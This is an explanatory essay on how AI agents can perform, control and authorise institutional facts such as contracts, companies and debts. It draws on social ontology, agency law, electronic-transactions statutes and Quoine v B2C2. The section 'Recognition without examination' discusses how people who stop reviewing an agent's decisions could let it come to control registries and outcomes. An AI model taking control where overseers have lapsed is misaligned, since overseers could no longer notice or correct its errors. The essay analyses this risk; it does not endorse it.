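# How autonomous AI agents could create and control contracts, companies and other institutional facts

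## Institutional facts, legal entities and AI agents

Contracts, companies, ownership and money are institutional facts. They exist only because people and institutions give certain acts and records a particular status. For example, a signature counts as agreement, and an entry in a register counts as the start of a company. Until recently, a person was closely involved in almost every such act. AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal through many actions without a person approving each step. They now place orders and make payments, and 2026 proposals in Delaware and Argentina would let them run companies.

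Suppose a café owner lets an AI agent manage the stock. On Monday night the inventory file shows that coffee is running low, and the agent orders forty kilos through a supplier's website. The coffee arrives on Wednesday, and the owner now owes the supplier €600 without having looked at any of this.

An engineer with the server logs and footage from the loading door could reconstruct everything in that story except the debt. The debt has no weight or location, and someone who knew nothing about buying and selling could not discover it by examining the sacks or the servers.

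| What happens physically or in a computer | What it counts as |
|---|---|
| The agent transmits a form to the supplier's server | An order and, once the supplier confirms it, a contract |
| A van moves forty kilos of coffee across town | Delivery, and usually a transfer of ownership |
| The supplier's software adds a line to a file | A record of the debt, which exists with or without the line |
| Banks lower one number and raise another | Payment, which ends the debt |

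In *On Brute Facts* (1958), the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer, who delivers them and sends a bill. She argues that the customer's debt consists in those facts, in the context of institutions such as buying and selling, and not in any further fact. In another context, the same events amount to something else. If the customer and grocer were acting in an amateur film, the order, delivery and bill could all take place, and the customer could even eat the potatoes, without owing any money. Nobody can list in advance every circumstance that would prevent the debt, because one can always imagine another.

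Anscombe used "brute" as a relative term for the underlying facts. Carting potatoes to a house is brute compared with supplying them, which is brute compared with being owed for them. The debt is in turn brute compared with the fact that the customer is solvent.

The test environment is an AI agent's equivalent of the film set. If a developer runs the café's agent against a replica of the supplier's site, the messages may be the same and in the same order as on the real site, but they create no obligations.

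### Status, rules and powers

The vocabulary for institutional facts comes mainly from the American philosopher John Searle. As a rough test, Searle (2006) suggests in *Social Ontology* that a fact depends on us if it could not have existed had there never been any conscious beings. Gravity could still have acted between the earth and the moon, but a piece of paper could not have been a twenty-dollar bill, because paper and ink are money only if people have certain attitudes towards them. Whether the bill is money is still not a matter of opinion, and someone who believes it is not money is wrong.

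In a parable by Searle, a community builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but people still accept that they should not cross it. The line can no longer physically keep anyone out, but it still serves as a boundary because it has a *status function*, a role that a thing or person can perform only because others recognise it as having that role.

Some statuses follow from a general rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C", which Searle calls a *constitutive rule*. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, contrasts such rules with regulative ones, which govern behaviour that already exists. People could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use, but they couldn't checkmate an opponent without the rules of chess. Constitutive rules also build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence,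 uttering the sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as a contract. The café's order has the same layered structure, starting with electrical signals and ending with a €600 obligation.

A status stays in force through *collective recognition*, which is weaker than approval. Searle's example is property, which people continue to recognise despite its massively unjust distribution around the world. A status carries *deontic powers*, his term for rights, duties, permissions and authority. A driver with a parking ticket has a reason to pay, whether or not the driver wants to. The café's debt gives the owner the same kind of reason, which persists even while the owner and supplier are asleep.

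In Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language*, institutional facts begin with a *declaration*, a speech act or document that makes something the case by representing it as the case. For example, a chair adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. Similarly, the officials who put the words "this note is legal tender for all debts public and private" on American banknotes were making the notes legal tender, not reporting that they already were. Searle holds that every institutional fact starts with a representation of this form and lasts because people keep representing it as a fact, often without noticing, as when a speaker introduces someone as the president. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* covers both Searle's theory and rival theories that explain institutions through the coordination of individual choices.

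Searle's first version of the theory had trouble explaining money and companies. It treated money as pieces of paper (X) that count as currency (Y), but most money is not paper. A bank keeps a balance for each customer, and a purchase lowers the buyer's balance and raises the seller's. A company is not a physical object either. Founders who incorporate a business in California create the corporation by declaration, with a mailing address and a list of officers and stockholders, and no building or group of people turns into the corporation. The philosopher Barry Smith, who pointed this out to Searle, calls such a status a "free-standing Y term" because there is no X that counts as the Y. The status consists of powers and duties among people.

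An AI agent can produce the document that founds a company or the message that moves money, without handling any physical material. This is a large part of why software can do so much with money and companies.

Yet a record of an institutional fact is separate from the fact itself. Searle compares this to blindfold chess, where the players use symbols for the pieces but the symbols never become pieces. Similarly, if a bank clerk types an extra zero into an account, the recorded balance changes, but the customer has no right to the extra money. Missing records cause a different problem. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto's observation that in countries such as Egypt, many people occupy land that their neighbours recognise as theirs but hold no title deed. They have real powers over the land, but only until a bank or a government asks for official proof, so they cannot borrow against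 it.

### Legal persons and legal entities

A debt must be owed by a *legal person*, which is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes two forms that most legal systems recognise. Natural persons have the status because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human entities to which the law grants certain rights and duties. Most are companies, but they also include temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Businesses usually call a juridical person a "legal entity". If the café is a limited company, the company owes the €600, and the supplier normally has no claim on the owner's savings.

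Lawyers have never agreed on what a company is. Some see it as a set of private arrangements among people, with "person" as shorthand. Others see it as a creation of the state, as the United States Supreme Court did in 1819 when it described a corporation as an artificial being "existing only in contemplation of law". Realists hold that a company acquires interests and an identity of its own, beyond those of its members. Courts have not needed to settle the question, and Chesterman observes that, whatever the theory, the state decides whether to grant legal recognition. A state could therefore make an AI system a legal person if it chose to. Chesterman accepts that most states could do this, but thinks that none should at present.

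An AI system does not need to be a legal person to take part in commerce. American statutes on electronic transactions give legal effect to what electronic agents do without treating them as persons. Chesterman compares the software to a pen, in that a mistake made with it still binds the user.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Lawyers and programmers use the word "agent" differently, which causes much confusion. In law, agency is a relationship between persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines it as a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows assent that another person, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The purpose is usually to deal with somebody else. Desai and Riedl (2026) stress in *Using Agency Law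 to Tame AI Agents* that the law of agency always takes account of a third party, such as a seller who needs to know whether a contract with the agent binds the principal.

The answer depends on authority, which extends beyond explicit instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask any questions. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, but the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss would consent. The choice therefore probably falls within the assistant's actual authority, in which case the boss must pay for the courier.

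Only persons can stand in this relationship, so the Institute's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as principals or agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) reports an apparent consensus behind this position but finds it thinly argued, because the commentary qualifies it with the words "at present", cites only one article in support and omits earlier opposing scholarship. One compromise in the literature is that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. For now, the café's AI agent is not legally the owner's agent.

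Kolt uses "AI agent" for systems with the technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Kolt's 2025 draft of *Governing AI Agents* describes such a system as built around a language model, with planning methods, external memory and tools added. The planning methods break a large task into smaller ones, and the memory stores information for later steps. The tools connect the model to websites and other software, so that it can search, read a company's files, or supply a user's credentials and complete a payment.

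By late 2026, AI agents can handle a good deal of ordinary business. They work through accounts that people have opened for them, make payments, negotiate terms and run for many hours unattended. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up whose founder hires no team and instead has AI agents research the market, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. Nobody supervises the agents after the first instructions. Kolt says the example is not hypothetical, and argues that it is a short step from there to agents that buy data under contract and negotiate licences. Companies have also let AI models run small shops. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI progress, which places agents that can act for a user over several days at stage three and systems that function as entire organisations at stage five.

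Desai and Riedl mention a business that the *New York Times* profiled in April 2026 as a $1.8 billion company. Its chief executive used AI tools to set up the sales site, generate advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted customers wrong prices, he honoured them. The software could not have honoured them itself, because it was not a legal person and could not owe anything.

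### Blockchains and smart contracts

Software can also hold assets without a bank. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies. The computers follow shared rules about which new entries are valid and group the entries into blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone changed an old entry, the later fingerprints would no longer match. An asset on the ledger moves when somebody signs an instruction with a private key, a long secret number. The rules require a valid signature, which either a person or a program can produce. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain. It runs when a user or another program calls it, and it can hold assets and pay them out as its code provides. It isn't necessarily a legal contract, because it may not involve an agreement. Some groups pool their money and vote through such programs,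 and call the result a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. In Searle's terms, the numbers on the ledger are representations, and they confer wealth only while enough people accept that ledger as the record of who has what.

### Performing, controlling and authorising

A complete technical record of what an AI agent did can leave open what it did institutionally. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, a paper written with Fred Morstatter, demonstrates this with a simulation. Sixteen software providers and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning skill serve eight customers, who post sixty-four paid tasks. The same scenario runs under three sets of rules:

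- Each copy is a new supplier, which owns its skill, bears the duty to perform and collects the payment.
- The copy creates no new participant. The original provider licenses the skill and collects the payment, while a temporary executor with no account does the work and disappears.
- Each copy is a successor to the original. It inherits a standing commitment but no money, and a task binds the whole family of copies until one of them performs it.

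The routes, results and completion times are identical in all three runs by design, because all three versions share one underlying program. The runs have forty, twenty-four and forty economic participants respectively, and the owners, debtors and payees differ across all three. No task fails in any run. The simulation therefore shows that the arrangements are coherent enough to run, but not how they would work if real money were involved and parties broke their promises.

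Something outside the technical record has to determine who owns what and who owes what. An analysis of AI agents must therefore distinguish between performing an act, controlling its result and supplying the authority behind it.

An AI agent *performs* an institutional act when its output counts as the act. The café's agent does this with each order, as does an agent that files a company's founding document with a public registry. The order and the filing take effect under someone else's authority, because a person chose to use the agent and the law of sale or company law attaches consequences to the message.

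An AI agent *controls* an institutional fact when its actions determine in practice what happens to something that already exists, such as a bank balance or a company's daily business. Control doesn't require a legal right. A thief with the password controls a bank account without owning the money in it, and an AI agent with the only copy of a private key can move the assets regardless of who legally owns them.

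Someone *authorises* an act if they are a source of its force. Searle's most general formula for institutional power is "We accept (S has power (S does A))". Performing the act means doing A. Authorising it means being able to confer the power on S, or belonging to the "we" whose acceptance makes it a power. In the café, the owner can confer the power, and the owner's community and its legal system make up the "we".

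An AI agent can do and control a great deal without gaining any authority of its own. A founder might set up a company, give an agent the bank login and the only key to the company's digital assets, and never check on it again. The agent would then perform nearly all of the company's acts and control nearly all of its assets, but its authority to do so would come from the founder's one instruction and a state's company law.

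## Who has the power to create an institutional fact

An AI agent can file the document that founds a company, and the company then exists. Philosophers disagree about why. Searle attributes its existence to the community's acceptance, while others attribute it to stable patterns of behaviour or to the legal procedure that the filing follows. An AI agent can follow a procedure and behave in a stable way, but it is much less clear that it can accept anything. The theories therefore differ on whether a system with no intentional states of its own (states that are about something, such as beliefs and plans) could create an institutional fact.

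### Declarations and acceptance

In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle argues that declarations create all institutional facts. He calls this "a very strong theoretical claim", and the book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed with that description.

The argument starts from differences between kinds of speech act. A statement such as "the shop is shut" is supposed to match the world, and it is false if the shop is open. An order or a promise is supposed to make the world match the words, as when the owner tells an assistant to shut the shop. Searle explains that a declaration does both at once, as when a government declares war.

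Many declarations work only because of an earlier one. Searle's example is company formation in California, where the corporations code lets people, partnerships, associations and existing corporations form a new corporation by executing and filing articles of incorporation. By enacting the code, the legislature declared that later declarations of a certain kind would create corporations. Founders make such a declaration when they file suitable articles. Deakin (2017), in *Tony Lawson's Theory of the Corporation*, quotes Searle's explanation of why the corporation is not identical with any group of people. If it were, the group would have to accept the corporation's liabilities, which limited liability is meant to prevent.

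Some statuses need no rule or procedure. Searle imagines a group whose members keep saying that they should not decide anything until Sally arrives. By treating Sally as the boss, the group has made her the boss, even though nobody appointed her.

Searle has long denied that running a program is enough to give a machine intentional states. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* summarises his "Chinese Room" thought experiment, in which an English speaker follows written instructions for handling Chinese symbols and produces correct Chinese sentences without understanding them. If Searle is right, an AI agent that files articles of incorporation is not declaring anything. The filing can still create a company, because its authority comes from the founder and the legislature, and ultimately from the people who accept the legislature's power to make law. But his theory does seem to rule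 out AI agents setting up an institution of their own that no people recognise.

The Cambridge economist Tony Lawson thinks Searle overstates what declarations can do. Lawson (2015), in *Comparing Conceptions of Social Ontology*, describes an organiser who finds a sponsor, declares that a symphony orchestra exists and advertises the positions. The declaration succeeds only if qualified musicians join and the wider community comes to accept the orchestra as a working body. Lawson sees incorporation the same way. It treats a community as if it were a person, so it requires a community, or at least the prospect of one.

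On that view, it is doubtful whether software alone can make up a company. But company law requires less. Deakin points out that corporate groups routinely include companies that have no employees and exist to hold capital or comply with a regulation, and that many countries let one person be the only shareholder and the only director. Lawson's view better fits the exceptional cases in which courts disregard a company as a sham. Deakin suggests that they may do so because there is no productive activity behind it.

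### Debts, documents and mistakes

Barry Smith's objection concerns what, if anything, underlies a status. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), a published exchange, discusses debts, which are a harder case for the formula "X counts as Y" than banknotes are. An IOU records a debt but is not the debt, and many debts have no IOU. Smith argues that such a debt does not consist of traces in people's memories either, because destroying the traces would not destroy the debt.

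He also imagines a Dutch painting found in the cellars of the Lucca family in Genoa. After ten years, investigators establish that the painting's owner met the family's representatives in Amsterdam a century ago, and that nobody has a competing claim. The family received its ownership documents only yesterday. But if the family owns the painting now, it also owned it during the decades when it had no documents.

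In this exchange, Smith treated rights and debts as existing separately from the documents that record them. He later argued that people can create claims and obligations by signing, stamping or filing documents.

Searle accepted the distinction between money and records of it. Otherwise he thought Smith had misread him, because a status needs something physical at most when it begins. A promise made on Tuesday takes seconds to say, but the obligation continues on Wednesday. A corporation likewise continues to exist after its founders have finished creating it.

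Smith also asked how a whole community could be mistaken. If a forger floods Albania with fake dollars and everyone there accepts them, the notes count as dollars in Albania without being dollars. If someone secretly murders a homeowner, alters the property records and passes as the owner, everyone wrongly recognises the murderer's ownership. Searle answered that people accept general criteria for what makes a dollar genuine or a person an owner, and that the fakes fail those criteria even where everyone is fooled. In his account, institutional facts still depend on acceptance, but people have to accept the criteria rather than each particular dollar or owner.

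In *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations*, Almäng thinks this reply is partly right but too coarse. A damaged but genuine dollar meets every criterion, yet it buys nothing if Albanian shopkeepers mistake it for a forgery. Almäng therefore separates an item's institutional status from its working power. The status usually depends on a general description that people accept. "Anyone born in the United States is a citizen", for example, covers people whom nobody has ever considered individually. Working power depends on how people treat the particular item. Something can also have the power without the status, as when a tax authority makes someone pay more than the law requires.

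If a filing produced by an AI agent meets the general description of a valid one, the company can exist even though no person has read the filing or thought about that particular company. But the company can't use a bank account until a bank treats it as real.

### Institutions as stable behaviour

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala proposed a different theory in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2014). They describe institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning each person does best by following the rules as long as the others do. In their simplified model of property, which Searle sets out in his reply, each of two players uses a piece of land if he or she occupied it first, and stays off if the other player did.

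The arrangement is stable because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose that having the land to oneself is worth 2, staying off is worth 0, and a fight over it leaves each player with −1. If Ann arrived first, she gets 2 by using the land and would get 0 by leaving. Bob gets 0 by staying off and would get −1 by moving in. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, because both players base their choices on the same outside event, here who arrived first.

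Hindriks and Guala summarise the two strategies in the single rule that the first occupier has a right to exclusive use. They conclude that a constitutive rule, such as "first occupation counts as ownership", reduces to ordinary rules about what to do.

Searle objects that the word "right" appears in their summary but nowhere in the strategies. The strategies are instructions, whereas an owner with a right to the land may use it or leave it idle. Leaving the police aside, his only reason to drive on the right in the United States is that everyone else does. But his reason to keep a promise does not depend on whether other people keep theirs, and for all he knows most people break most of their promises. Searle also doubts that property arises in the way the model suggests. The closest American example he can find is the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave settlers 160 acres if they lived on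 the land and farmed it for five years. But the federal government imposed that rule, and families cheated by claiming adjacent plots.

Searle argues persuasively that a pair of strategies does not contain a right. His claim that equilibria are irrelevant is less convincing, because he agrees with Kant that promising would disappear if everybody broke every promise. An institution apparently needs some minimum of stable behaviour, even if that behaviour can't explain why anyone has an obligation.

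The land model would work just as well if Ann and Bob were programs, since each would only have to check who arrived first and act accordingly. Language models in experiments have already settled on shared conventions. On a pure equilibrium view, then, stable behaviour may be enough to create an institution, whether or not the participants have intentional states. Hindriks and Guala also require representations of the institution, which excludes animals that coordinate without having institutions. This requirement may not exclude AI agents, which can state a rule and refer to it when they act. Searle complains that Hindriks and Guala never explain what representing something involves, and without an explanation their theory leaves the case of AI open.

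### Deferring to laws and contracts

Torrengo, in *Institutional Externalism*, accepts that something like Searle's account works for four friends who divide up the chores on a camping trip. He argues that it fails for companies and contracts, because people know too little about them for their beliefs to create the detailed rights and duties that people have. Few people could list the powers and duties of a chief executive, or the terms they accepted when they last updated their music software.

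His other objection is that everybody can be wrong about an institutional fact. Suppose that football team A beats team B 3–1, but a drug makes everyone in the stadium relive the previous year's match, which B won 3–1. Broadcasters then spread the wrong score, and the whole country mistakenly believes that B won. When the truth came out, people would say that they had been wrong about the result, not that the result had changed.

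Torrengo concludes that people in institutional settings share only a general intention to treat the products of established procedures, such as laws, contracts and declarations, as valid. He calls these products "enactments". The content of an enactment determines who has which rights and duties, even if nobody has that content in mind. A marriage depends partly on what the couple did at the ceremony and partly on two enactments, the marriage law and the certificate. Companies and debts have no physical part, so they depend only on enactments.

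Torrengo tests the idea with a typing error. One friend promises another five euros, but they mistakenly type 500 when they write up the promise. Between friends, the debt is still five euros. If the writing is part of an institutional procedure, he thinks the parties must take a further step to change the text before the obligation changes. Courts can correct some of these errors, but going to court is itself an established procedure.

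Under this theory, AI agents could create many institutional facts, because a filing that satisfies the procedure takes effect whether or not its author had intentional states or any person read it. The procedure may still restrict who can act. California's list of those who may form a corporation does not include AI agents, so an agent can prepare and send the articles of incorporation but cannot be the founder. Procedures also depend on people continuing to defer to them, though people need not accept each company or contract individually. Torrengo allows that a small group can impose a procedure by force, but he expects a population that turns against a procedure to try to abolish it.

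### Are AI systems intentional agents?

Searle's answer would change if AI systems did have intentional states. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List thinks there are good reasons to regard many of them as agents with beliefs and desires. He builds on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

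A thermostat does not qualify, because a mechanical explanation works equally well and is simpler. List says the same of a chess computer. People's behavior often can't be explained without referring to their beliefs and goals, and List says this could also be true of an AI system too complex to explain in any other way. Critics object that language models give inconsistent answers to different prompts, so their outputs may not reflect any stable beliefs. List follows the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in replying that this is largely an empirical question, because a system trained only to predict text might predict it better if it had internal states that function as beliefs.

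He makes a similar argument about corporations. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as an agent that chooses among options to maximise profit. An organised group can also meet the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires, with people doing the job that circuits do in a computer.

Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another in particular situations, as part of holding one another to account, rather than a property that a system has to some degree. They suggest that it would seem strange for users to blame an AI agent for a failure when the model cannot learn from the experience. They also warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by attributing harm to their AI products. In their view, society should license AI systems to act in limited areas and make clear who is accountable. California has already both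 granted and revoked such permission for autonomous vehicles.

List asks what best explains a system's behaviour, while Timaite and Castelle ask who must answer for it, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. List himself says that agency is not enough for moral responsibility.

Authority and accountability matter more than having a mind when creating institutional facts. A stranger has beliefs and desires but cannot dissolve somebody else's company without the authority to do so, while a clerk who has the authority to register a new company can do it without paying attention. Beliefs, desires and other intentional states would matter more if AI systems were to join the "we" whose acceptance keeps an institution in force. List's argument, if correct, would weaken Searle's reason for excluding them from that group. On Timaite and Castelle's account, people would first have to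 start treating the systems as accountable members of it.

### Recognition without examination

Even if an AI agent's power comes from human acceptance, people may not be able to restrain the agent. They might delegate a task, find that the agent does it well, and stop checking its outputs but still treat them as valid, until the agent is deciding what happens.

Suppose a company registry uses an AI agent to check filings. In the first month, officials review every decision. After a year with very few errors, they review none, though banks and courts rely on the register as much as before. The officials can still overrule the agent, but because they no longer review its decisions, they don't know which ones they would want to overrule.

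Searle's theory supports part of this argument, because people can recognize a status without paying attention to it. He observes that people in a healthy political system take statuses for granted until they become "part of the furniture", and that statuses tend to work best when nobody notices them. The agent's decisions would therefore keep their force even if nobody examined them.

But recognizing something without examining it does not always transfer control. People often rely on contracts they haven't read, and this gives the printer no power because the printer has no say in the terms. The registry's agent does have discretion, because it judges which filings meet the conditions. If it admits a company that fails them, the company might trade for years with the working power that Almäng describes but a doubtful legal status. Correcting the mistake would require someone who could compare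 the agent's decision with the original filing and the law.

Smith gives a historical example of people who controlled records removing the means of checking them. Between 1945 and 1949, the administration that expropriated property in East Germany painted over old titles in the land registers or removed the pages, then wrote in new ones. The old claims survived, and after reunification West Germans claimed 80 per cent of the private houses in Kleinmachnow, a small town near Berlin. On the island of Rügen, up to twelve people claimed the same property. Searle replied that these were disputes over who had the right to assign a status, which would have to be settled by judges and lawyers, or in the end "perhaps by armies and political movements". Controlling the registers had let the authorities decide for decades who could use the houses, but it had not settled who was entitled to them. The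 East German state could enforce the register entries, whereas an AI agent would have to rely on people to enforce its decisions.

An AI agent could gain more than control if people changed the criteria they accept. In Torrengo's football match, the goals determine the result, so the broadcasters can be wrong about who won. If the league adopted a rule that the winner is whichever team the scoring software displays, the software could no longer be wrong. Some registries already work similarly. In the United Kingdom, a certificate of incorporation is conclusive evidence that a company met the registration requirements, so an AI agent that issued certificates would settle whether each company had met them. Such a change can also happen informally, as it did with Sally. If a firm's staff keep saying that they had better not sign anything until the agent has cleared it, they have given the agent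 a status without deciding to.

People can withdraw their acceptance of an institutional fact, as most of Ethereum's users did in 2016 when they adopted a changed ledger after the DAO exploit. To do so, they need to notice that something is wrong, have another record to use, and get enough others to switch with them. An organisation that has stopped checking its agent's outputs is less likely to notice a problem, and may not have kept a second record.

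## How contracts are made when software acts for one or both sides

When the café's AI agent ordered forty kilos of coffee, the owner did not know about the order, and quite possibly nobody at the supplier did either. Traditionally, a contract needs an offer by one side and an acceptance by the other, and both sides must intend to be legally bound. A court may also have to decide whether whoever made the deal had authority to do so, and whether a mistake undermines it. All of this assumes that somebody was thinking about the deal. Courts and legislatures have mostly kept the old rules and applied them to the people behind the machines. This works well for a ticket machine, but less well for a system whose user can't predict what it will agree to.

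### Offer and acceptance

In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and a customer accepts by putting money in. The owner doesn't need to know about any particular customer. In 2007, the English High Court took a similar approach to software that let brokers buy insurance for their customers. The insurers had set the criteria in advance, and the software calculated quotes, assessed the risk and issued policies without referring back to them. The court held that the policies bound the insurers, even if the insurers were temporarily unaware of them. Both cases appear in the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned trades between two programs.

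In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) lets parties form contracts through software. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", a term that includes very simple programs and does not imply legal agency. Under Michigan's version, the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), the parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button that they are free not to click, knowing that the click will complete the purchase. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, adds that the ordinary substantive law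 determines the contract's terms.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as their actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid or unenforceable solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in its formation. Article 6 allows the terms to be in computer code or to depend on a changing source, such as a market price. According to the accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), the law covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic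 ones, including AI.

These rules remove one objection to a contract, but the parties still need an agreement that would be enforceable without the software. UETA's official comments give the example of two people who agree by email to a sale of widgets without mentioning a quantity. The emails meet the requirements for a writing and signatures, but the agreement is unenforceable because the law on sales of goods requires a quantity.

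### Intention and attribution

Common-law courts generally judge intention by what a reasonable person would have understood from the parties' words and conduct in the circumstances. The supplier therefore doesn't have to prove what the café's owner was thinking on Monday night, but it does have to show that the order was the café's.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments call an electronic agent a "tool" and count its output as an act of the person using it. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the café's order, a computer programmed to buy goods when it receives certain inventory information sends a purchase order with its owner's name on it. The supplier can prove in any manner that the order was the owner's act, including with evidence that a password or other security procedure worked.

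Under Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a system's actions are attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed. If they have not agreed one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The action is attributed to that person even if they did not know about the individual operation, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

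UNCITRAL's Model Law avoids calling AI systems "autonomous" or referring to their "decisions", because either word might imply that the systems have an independent will. Its drafters also considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but they left the matter to judges because existing legal requirements vary so much.

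Attributing an action to a person does not determine whether that person had authority to bind someone else. If a barista uses the café's AI agent to place an order, the order may be the barista's act under Article 7 of the Model Law, but the ordinary law of agency determines whether the barista had authority to commit the café. The Model Law does not change the law of agency or determine who must compensate whom when something goes wrong.

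### Mistakes and unexpected outputs

If the café's agent orders 4,000 kilos of coffee instead of 40, the order is still attributable to the café, so the owner needs some other legal ground for getting out of the contract.

UETA provides only limited help. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing an extra zero in an order, can sometimes undo it if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error and the individual acts promptly. When the café's own agent makes the error, the owner usually has to rely on the general law of mistake. E-SIGN has no separate rule for unexpected outputs.

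Under the Model Law, businesses generally bear the risk of what their systems do. Article 8, which states may choose to leave out, makes an exception if the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it. The exception covers unexpected actions caused by programming errors or outside interference, as well as those of systems working as designed.

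The 4,000-kilo order would probably qualify, because no café of that size could use so much coffee and the supplier had the earlier orders on file. An order for sixty kilos probably would not, because the supplier would have no reason to find it odd, so the owner would have to pay for it.

The parties can agree to divide the risk differently. The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for Europe, adopted rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts in 2025. It also has a project on standard terms for businesses that let automated systems make their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft from that project, which the Institute has not yet approved.

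### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, continually offering to buy and sell so that other customers always had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program placed these orders automatically, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which could no longer fetch prices and stopped placing orders for ether against bitcoin. Quoine did about 98% of the market-making, so the list of open orders slowly emptied.

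B2C2, an English trading firm, used software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Boonen realised that it could not calculate a price if the order list were empty, so he gave it a fallback price. He first chose a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10. The market rate at the time of the dispute was about 0.04.

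Two other customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly used the open orders to estimate what it would cost them to buy the ether back. On 19 April there were so few orders that the estimate soared, and the software flagged the customers as possibly unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, working through more and more expensive offers until it reached B2C2's.

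In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. The buyers did not have enough bitcoin, so their accounts went negative. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the transfers. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's term that filled orders were irreversible.

The Singapore Court of Appeal held that each contract had formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, although neither side knew that there would be a contract or what its terms would be. Quoine argued that the contracts were void or could be set aside because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a mistake by one party makes a contract void at common law if it concerns a term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside under its more flexible equitable powers if the other party ought to have known of the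 mistake and behaved unconscionably.

The judges rejected the argument by four to one. In the majority's view, the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but they were not mistaken about the terms, because the programs had produced the prices exactly as their programmers intended.

The majority then considered whether, if there was a relevant mistake, B2C2 had the necessary knowledge. Since nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, the judges looked to the knowledge of Boonen, who had written the program. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, because someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to exploit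 it should not escape the consequences. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew nothing about the fault until after the trades.

Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2. Its reversal of the trades had changed the record of who held what but had not undone the contracts. The trial judge had still declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had since risen sharply, and had left damages for a later hearing.

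The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded if they had known what was happening. He thought such a trader would obviously have recognised an error, because Boonen had emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed the contracts to be set aside because the error was easy to reverse and no third party had acquired the bitcoin.

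The majority called this kind of test artificial. The parties had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms, and the judges saw no reason to give them one afterwards. That is a good argument when a price is bad in the ordinary way, since a trader might otherwise use it as an excuse to back out, but it is less persuasive when the price is 250 times the market rate, which neither side would have agreed to in person. Mance's test would be harder to apply at twice the market rate, for example, where reasonable traders might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

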